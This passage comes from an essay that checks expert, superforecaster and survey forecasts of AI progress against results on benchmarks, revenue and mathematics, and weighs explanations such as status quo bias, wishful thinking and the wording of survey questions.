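A single event with a probability of 25% is no great surprise, and the experts were hardly wrong about QuALITY. The superforecasters did worse, giving all four outcomes a low probability. However, the four questions are not independent. Systems that improve at mathematics tend to improve on both MATH and the olympiad, so one wrong view of language models could have caused most of these misses. This makes the misses weaker evidence against the forecasters than if the questions had been independent.

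Some of the superforecasters' error on MATH came from not knowing about recent progress. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were entering those forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* attributes their low numbers to their failure to foresee it. Their forecasts were much higher in the later stage, as they should have been if the superforecasters had lacked information earlier. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again. The experts' early forecasts were higher, perhaps because they had heard of Minerva in time.

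Steinhardt had thought in 2022 that AI researchers underestimated progress more than professional forecasters did, but the tournament changed his mind. He attributed the difference partly to effort, since his earlier opinion came from hallway conversations, whereas the experts in the tournament had to commit to numbers. He also thought that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

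Investment matters more here than it did for Minerva. Cotra and Piper report that both groups in the tournament predicted the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* converts the participants' answers into yearly growth in spending, which is about 6 to 11% for the superforecasters and about 6 to 20% for the experts, a broader group than the AI specialists. Epoch AI used 34 to 91%. Starting from Epoch's figure of $60 million, growth of 34% a year would give about $620 million after eight years, and 91% would give almost $11 billion.

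That question won't resolve until 2030, but the forecast was slow wherever in Epoch's range the true figure lies. It also shows how an error about spending can carry over into forecasts of AI capabilities. A forecaster who expects spending to grow by 10% a year has good reason to expect modest progress, and her mistake is in the spending figure. A commenter on Cotra and Piper's post who had looked up the full report said the experts started with much higher cost estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, so the discussion seems to have moved them in the wrong direction.

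### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The tournament also included questions about green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air. The forecasters expected too much progress on both.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
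| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The same superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Status quo bias doesn't explain both errors, because people who lean towards no change would not have forecast an air capture industry 32 times its actual size.

Wishful thinking could explain the pattern. Most people would like cheap clean hydrogen, and many participants in a tournament about human extinction presumably feared rapid progress in AI. But the organisers did not measure what participants wanted, so the only evidence for these wishes is the forecasting errors.

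The differences between the groups give some reason to doubt that fear of AI made forecasters expect slow progress. Karger and colleagues found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI. If fear had that effect, the specialists should have predicted slower progress than the superforecasters, but they gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes. This is not decisive, because people who expect fast progress have more reason to be afraid, which could hide a smaller tendency for fear to lower forecasts.

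The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on all six questions. Their forecasts were therefore closer to the outcome on AI and further from it on climate technology, although the two subjects had largely different experts. Perhaps people who spend their careers on a technology want it to matter. They may also have chosen their field because they already expected it to change the world, or they may hear more about promising projects than about failed ones.

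Later events caused part of the error in the hydrogen forecasts. Producers surveyed for *Business Breakthrough Barometer Short Loop Hydrogen* (2024), by the business association WBCSD, reported that costs had broadly risen since 2022, although they had expected them to fall. Some cited increases of up to 50% in the price of plants and renewable electricity. The US Department of Energy (2024) likewise attributed higher estimates to electricity, installation and the cost of capital. If the whole cost of hydrogen had risen by 50%, the price without that rise would have been $5.00. The superforecasters would have been nearly right about that price, but the experts' forecast would still have been well below it. This calculation is generous to both groups because 50% is the top of the reported range.

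Another possible explanation requires neither bias. A forecaster who can't tell which technologies will surge and which will stall may sensibly expect moderate progress from all of them. Her forecasts will then be too low for those that surge and too high for those that stall, just as energy forecasts were too low for solar power and often too high for hydrogen. This explanation fits the hydrogen forecast better than the air capture forecast, which was not moderate at all.

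### Forecasters against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with two rules that require no subject knowledge. One is to predict no change, and the other is to extend the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule over the 38 questions.

The questions favoured the rules. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, and others concerned quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH, so its good average over all 38 questions doesn't make it a good rule for forecasting AI. That average does suggest that too much faith in the status quo was not the forecasters' main weakness overall. If it had been, a rule that assumes no change at all should have done worse than they did.

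Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Expertise therefore helped on the AI questions but did not give the experts a clear lead over the superforecasters overall.

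Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. The median forecasts did somewhat better than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they still did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median does not correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as the low forecasts for MATH, because it only cancels errors that point in different directions.

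The organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term fears to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. People who thought AI might end humanity were about as accurate as those who thought the idea far-fetched. Accuracy was measured across all subjects, so fear or confidence may still have distorted the AI forecasts in particular, but the result doesn't support claims from either side that their opponents are simply bad forecasters.

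### The Metaculus tournament

The tournament had only a few AI questions with known answers. A 2023 analysis by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, covers more. The organisation commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts covered periods ranging from six months to more than six years.

The analysis tested for bias by measuring where each result fell in the distribution the Metaculus forecasters had given. For an unbiased forecaster, a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. If the results cluster at the top, the forecasts were too low. Across all the questions, the results were spread evenly enough to show no bias.

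Errors in the separate categories had cancelled out in the total. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new papers in particular areas of AI research. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that result could be chance.

The other measures are doubtful stand-ins for AI progress. One computing question concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence of how people forecast AI after it had become a huge business. According to the analysis, nobody had thoroughly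 checked the results.

Even so, no single bias easily explains the pattern. Someone who dreads rapid progress in AI should want both benchmark scores and computing power to grow slowly, yet the forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power. Exponential growth bias should have made them underestimate computing power too, and probably do worse on longer forecasts, but their accuracy did not change with the length of the forecast. Metaculus users may be good at extending exponential curves, in which case their low benchmark forecasts need another explanation, such as the lack of any long curve to extend.

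## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI researchers registered almost no forecasts in Steinhardt's contest, and the 2022 tournament included only a small group of AI specialists. The best record of what the wider profession expected is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its main questions have hardly changed since 2016.

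### Four surveys

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers, about a fifth of those invited, answered the first survey. The first two surveys went to authors from two conferences, and the later ones went to authors from six venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for it and received 2,052 answers, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after excluding answers from people it had invited by mistake.

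The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who get this question are told to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Other respondents are asked when machines will be able to do every occupation.

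| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | Change | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 1 year earlier | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 13 years earlier | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 5 years earlier | 2098 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059 and changed it to 2060 after cleaning the data.

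These dates do not come from asking each person for one year and averaging the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through the three points, which gives that person's probability *Fᵢ*(*t*) for every year *t*. It then takes the average over all *n* respondents:

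*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)) / *n*

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The method can produce a date that few respondents believe in. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are sure that HLMI will arrive in 10 to 20 years, and the other 49 are sure that it will take 80 to 100. The average probability reaches 50% after just under 20 years. If two people switch from the first group to the second, it reaches 50% after just over 80. Real answers are less divided, but wherever the average curve is nearly flat, a small change in opinion can move the date a long way. This is one reason to be wary of the large swings in the date for all occupations.

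Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how much such choices matter. He combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On their own, those figures would make AI researchers seem much more cautious than the headline date of 2047 does.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved enormously in those years. A stable date need not indicate status quo bias, because a forecaster who sees progress going as she expected has no reason to change her date. Forecasts that always put HLMI the same number of years away would be a clearer sign of bias. In these surveys, the number of years fell from 45 to 38, then 24, then 18.

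In 2019, Baobao Zhang and others resurveyed a small group of people who had answered the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the group's combined date for HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Yet the researchers in the 2019 survey expected many specific milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

### How the wording changes the date

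AI Impacts asks about timing in two formats. Half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a year for each. The other half see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each. In 2023, the respondents who gave years put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, while those who gave probabilities put a 50% chance on it by 2057. AI Impacts had assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

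The earlier surveys showed the same pattern. People who see a list of periods running to 50 years may take 50 years to be a reasonable time to wait, much as the last commissioner's figure influenced the students in the water question. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and weight them equally, so the 2047 date depends partly on that decision.

The difference between tasks and occupations is larger still. In 2023 the forecast date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Yet an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier.

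Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes this gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues undisturbed. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may predict when firms will replace their workers even though the question is about feasibility. The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads them to give a later date.

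From 2016 to 2022, the two measures moved in opposite directions. The date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved about 25 years later. Choosing one measure over the other could therefore make researchers seem to have become either more or less excited about AI.

Other answers also suggest that many respondents had not thought much about these questions before. Grace and colleagues asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding or training data. Suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, probably because they misunderstood the question. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although the dates respondents gave varied very widely.

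Many respondents probably have no ready opinion about the year 2047 and work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If the answer would have been 17 years later in another format, then an average that turns out ten years too late is poor evidence that experts consistently expect too little change, because the format could have caused the whole error.

Sensitivity to wording can't explain the revision between 2022 and 2023, however, because AI Impacts used the same formats both times. Even the format that gave the later date in 2023 put it 34 years away, closer than the combined figure of 37 years from the year before. Sensitivity to wording also can't explain an error much larger than the difference between formats, and at least one forecast in the surveys seems to have missed by that much.

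### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but since 2016 AI Impacts has also asked about specific tasks, 32 of which appear in every survey. In a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, the writer Scott Alexander reviewed the 2016 task forecasts. Of those he could score, about as many were too early as too late, which shows no sign of a general bias. Mullins also found no sign of one in forecasts about older technologies.

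Four of the 2016 forecasts illustrate how mixed the record is.

| Task | 50% chance, as forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by then |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Arguably achieved in 2023, with GPT-4 |
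| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | about 2050 | Apparently achieved in 2025 |

The evidence for the last one comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. The best human entrant had scored 90.

Counting early and late forecasts gives every error the same weight, although the Putnam forecast missed by 25 years and the essay forecast by about three. The count also depends on when the forecasts are scored. In 2023 the Putnam forecast was still open, so it could not count as an error. A forecast for 2050 can be shown to be too late as soon as the milestone is reached, but it cannot be shown to be too early until 2050 has passed. Any scoring done now will therefore miss all the long-range forecasts that are too early, while including those already shown to be too late.

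The definition of success also leads to scoring errors in the other direction, making the researchers look too hopeful. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chooses to, but people who score these forecasts tend to count an unattempted task as a failure. No such laboratory made a serious effort at Angry Birds, so the forecast for 2019 may have been right. Some of the forecasts that Alexander counted as too early may also have been about unattempted tasks.

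Respondents may also disagree about whether AI can already do a task. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on its list, including any that AI could arguably do by then, and respondents still gave future dates for them. Some presumably hadn't heard about the advances, while others may have interpreted the tasks more strictly.

The milestone forecasts give little support to the idea that researchers expect the world to stay as it is. In 2023 they gave most of the 39 listed tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI could build a complete payment-processing site and write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. Most also said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first.

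Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later, while the general forecast, for HLMI, moved 13 years earlier. Part of the reason is that most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. But the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 also seems to have changed respondents' general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

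### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The forecast that now looks worst is for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. The median estimate in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The question gives the Millennium Prize problems as an example, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

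In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved another problem, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever or can break down.

According to Todd, nobody had formally validated the result as of 24 October 2026, and he expects that validation could take several years. The Clay Institute considers a solution only if it was published at least two years ago and mathematicians generally accept it, so it can't confirm this one before late 2028. Caution is sensible. In 2014 the Kazakh mathematician Mukhtarbay Otelbaev announced a solution to the same problem, and other mathematicians soon found a mistake in it. OpenAI also has an obvious commercial interest in being believed.

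The forecast could be wrong even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, because the question covers long-standing open problems in general. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the papers in October. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A computer check shows that a proof is valid but not that the problem was important, so people can still disagree about which of these results would count.

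If any of them does, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Different wording would not have removed the error. One format of the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) produced a forecast half as far in the future as the other, but halving 30 years still gives 2039.

Respondents may have thought 2026 possible even though their median was 2054. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply about a 4% chance within the first 21 months. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls that "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted such results. When Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

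The researchers had no trend to extend, because AI had not yet solved any famous open problems on its own. They could have looked at scores on problems with known answers, which were rising quickly, but those scores don't show when a system will find an idea that no person has had. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new ideas. That was a specific and fair reason to expect slow progress at the time, though it now seems to have been mistaken.

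On 20 December 2024, late in the month of the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which earlier systems had scored below 2%. Few respondents can have taken this result into account.

Before then, though, new information had not brought this forecast closer. In 2023 researchers put the same milestone 27 years away, in 2050. In 2024 the date was about four years later, although the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier. Researchers now expected machines to do every human task by 2042 but not to solve a famous open problem until 2054. This combination is odd but not strictly a contradiction, since people have not solved these problems either, and a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need another decade to solve one. Probably few respondents had this combination in mind, because each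 answered only a few of the questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Opinions this far apart are unlikely to come from a shared bias alone.

### Who becomes an AI researcher

AI Impacts has argued that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to go into the field. Someone who thought in 2010 that AI would achieve little for a century had good reason to study something else. If AI Impacts is right, AI researchers should give earlier dates in surveys than equally well-informed people who did not choose AI as a career.

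Correcting for selection into the field would move the forecast dates later and put the maths forecast even further from the apparent result, which makes the slow forecasts harder to excuse. The selection effect may well have been real but too weak to outweigh whatever made researchers expect slow progress.

Selection can also bias forecasts in the opposite direction, toward later dates. Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents. These researchers knew about unreleased systems and might have given earlier dates. No one has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

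Researchers who answer the surveys may also differ from those who ignore the invitation. In the peer-reviewed version of their 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they compared only known characteristics, which do not include researchers' unspoken expectations about AI. In the forum discussion *2022 ai expert survey results*, a member of one of the survey teams wrote that there was probably no data on selection bias and that they could not think of a good way to measure it.

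The forecast dates could have shifted because different people answered, even if no one changed their mind. The 2022 survey repeated the old questions with mostly new people, and the 2023 survey recruited from four more publication venues. Grace and colleagues found that the added venues made no notable difference. Respondents with a first degree from Asia, however, expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if their share had risen by 20 percentage points in one year, the date would have moved by only about two years.

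People new to the field can't explain much of the 13-year revision either. The 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022, and ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so hardly any of them had entered the field because of it. Most of the revision must have come from established researchers changing their minds after seeing what the new systems could do. That fits a earlier lack of information better than a fixed attachment to the status quo, although researchers less attached to it might have revised their forecasts sooner, since GPT-3 had been public since 2020.

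AI researchers disagree about how fast they want AI to develop. Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents to the 2024 survey said a faster pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. If these wishes pulled their forecast dates in both directions, much of the effect of wishful thinking would cancel out in the average.

Wishful thinking could still show up in individual answers. AI Impacts has published anonymised responses from the series, so someone could check whether researchers who want slower progress also give later dates. Such a link would be the first real sign of wishful thinking in these surveys. Finding no link would be weaker evidence against it, because people who expect fast progress have more reason to fear it, as in the 2022 tournament, and this could hide the effect.

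## Expert panels of 2025 and 2026 against the results

AI Impacts mostly asks researchers to forecast decades ahead. Since late 2024, two other groups have made much shorter-term forecasts, some of which can already be checked. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The other group is 421 people who took a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. LEAP's benchmark forecasts were far too low, while the AI Digest group's were mostly close. Both groups underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

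### LEAP's forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from companies, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Participants answer five or six questions about once a month and explain their answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

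The first survey, in the summer of 2025, included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's o3 had done well the previous December. LEAP's forecasts were for Tiers 1–3, which had 300 problems in the original version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and left out the 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. The best score at the time was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI systems passed the experts' forecast more than four years early. Epoch corrected errors in the problems in 2026, which may account for part of the latest rise.

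Before o3, the record was about 2%. The rise from 2% to 19% is 2.44 logits, and the rise from 19% to 75% is 2.55. The median expert therefore expected about as much progress in the next five and a half years as there had been in the previous eight months. Much of the earlier rise had come in a single jump. OpenAI had claimed about 25% for o3 in December, although LEAP's 19% presumably counts only tests that Epoch ran itself. That jump was some reason to expect a slowdown, but a weak reason to expect progress at an eighth of its recent pace.

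Later in 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that the best single run had scored 29%, but that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. If a model can solve a problem occasionally, a later one will probably solve it reliably, so the 57% figure gives some idea of what later models will score in a single run.

The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, failed even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a LEAP survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.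 Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, which may include later results or a different set of problems.

A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When LEAP asked its question, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 later solved five. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so luck may explain part of the jump. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score any model would get, and luck usually raises the highest of many noisy scores.

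Revenue also grew faster than the panel expected. According to Todd, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

The panel's forecast of AI use at work started from a figure that was probably too low. LEAP asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist, and gave 2% as the current figure. That came from an early version of a study. A later version estimated the share in November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd says most people expected 4% by the end of 2025, when the result was 5.7%. They had expected the share to double, and doubling from 4.1% would have given a forecast of about 8%, which is too high, so this miss is weak evidence of bias.

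The experts did expect rapid change in self-driving cars, predicting that they would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. One panellist assumed that the fleet of Waymo, Google's sister company, would keep growing 2.3-fold a year, and got 18% of rides by the start of 2031. The median expert was therefore close to that trend, while superforecasters expected only 8%. If 20% is too high, nobody will know until the end of 2030, so LEAP's early results, like those for the AI Impacts milestones, will contain a larger share of forecasts that were too slow than the final results will.

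### The AI Digest survey

Epoch AI analysed the AI Digest survey together with the people who ran it. Most respondents were recruited through the website's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

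| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

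RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and work at the level of human experts scores 1. The RE-Bench result came from one model on five of the seven problems, so the near-perfect forecast may be partly due to chance. OSWorld covers simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and Cybench covers hacking competitions. The starting scores include o3's, although some respondents answered before the organisers added it.

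For the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts implied gains of between 0.75 and 1.53 logits. The actual gains ranged from 0.51 for SWE-bench Verified to 2.14 for Cybench. The forecast gains averaged 1.11 logits and the actual gains averaged 1.38. Respondents therefore underestimated progress a little overall, but their larger error was in predicting which benchmarks would improve most. Making moderate forecasts for everything produces this pattern, and may have done so for hydrogen in the 2022 tournament.

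Some of the respondents' reasons are on record. On Cybench, many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a system that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others said only that the tasks were hard, and they did not extrapolate from the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve and that companies were training their models specifically for this benchmark. Epoch thinks these were good arguments and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%, since models had solved 87% of the problems at least once.

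The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A model could reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and the forecasters underestimated how soon that would happen. Many had focused on another way to reach it, inventing a new kind of threat, and argued that a model would struggle to do so. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for this error, because the same people gave more than a 50% chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings for hacking and autonomy.

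As with working hours, the starting figure for revenue was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains less than half of the error. Confusion between annualised revenue and the year's total probably explains little, since only two of the 33 people who gave reasons clearly had the year's total in mind. Revenue grew much faster than these respondents expected, even though they expected faster AI progress than most people did.

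The forecasters expected far more Americans to see technology as the country's main problem than actually did. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group's forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. They were also slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that people's general outlook on AI largely determines their errors. It isn't a strong test, because forecasting high improved accuracy on Cybench but reduced it on SWE-bench Verified, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The group with later dates also contained few real sceptics, as nearly everyone expected HLMI by 2040.

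FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between the AI Digest group and LEAP. The group expected the score to rise by 0.75 logits in one year, while the median LEAP expert's forecast works out to about 0.47 logits a year. The group's forecast for 2025 was very good, but both rates would have been far too low for 2026. At the group's rate, the score would have risen from about 41% at the end of 2025 to 55% by September 2026, but it reached 94%.

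The AI Digest respondents expected faster progress than the LEAP experts, and wishful thinking can't explain the difference. Most of the AI Digest respondents saw a substantial risk of catastrophe, while 57.5% of the LEAP experts predicted in 2026 that AI would be good for the United States overall. If dread makes people forecast slower progress, the AI Digest respondents should have forecast the slowest progress. Within LEAP, the public was gloomier about AI than the experts and also expected slower progress. Wishful thinking could explain that difference, but the public may simply have known less about AI.

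### Todd's account of his own errors

Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he concluded that his forecasts had been too slow. He judged about three of the article's figures for the end of 2026 to be on track and three or four to be too low. He also joined LEAP in August 2025, where results fell outside his stated range on two forecasts, both of which were much too slow.

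Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older, slower trend, so he often chose a number about halfway between the two. Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. Over 21 months, it grows eightfold on the old trend and 38-fold on the new. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months will predict 14-fold growth, which is too low if the new trend holds. But if she thinks the two trends are equally likely, a forecast between them is sensible because it limits the error whichever continues.

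The other mistake was to judge benchmark progress in percentage points instead of on a scale like the logit. His LEAP forecasts for FrontierMath fit this account. The record was 19%, and he expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In percentage points, that is a fairly steady climb of about 10 points a year and then 16. In logits, his expected rate of progress doubles after 2026, and there was no obvious reason to expect that.

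Both mistakes can be explained without wishful thinking. Todd had publicly argued that AGI might be near, so fast progress would have made him look right, but he forecast progress that was too slow. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, as one would expect if his method rather than his motives had caused the errors. But this is his own assessment, and for most of the later forecasts, too little time has passed to prove them wrong.

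He worries that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Revenue grew from about $30 billion in December 2025 to $100 billion in July, and would reach about $234 billion after another five months at the same growth rate. His forecast is therefore close to the trend, although the December figure includes xAI and the July figure does not.

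*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems rapidly taking over AI research. Its writers meant it as the single most likely course of events, and their median would have been later. Todd cites an estimate from the same project that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. At that rate, something set two years after the scenario's start would happen about three to ten months late. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, and he thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

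*AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of AI but underestimated its revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year.

### Fast progress in an ordinary economy

Forecasts of slow change in the wider economy have held up better. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. Hanania, a political commentator, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him.

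The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, and Sayash Kapoor offered an explanation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. These steps happen at different speeds, and the last can be very slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

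One LEAP panellist made a related argument about bottlenecks. If AI makes half of the work on a project ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project still takes 55% as long as before. Even infinitely fast AI would only reduce that to 50%. As AI speeds up some tasks, the remaining tasks take up a larger share of the time, and improving AI's benchmark scores does little to speed those up.

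The surge in revenue is consistent with this account, because AI companies could earn several times what anyone predicted without visibly changing GDP. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a third of 1% of the American economy, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

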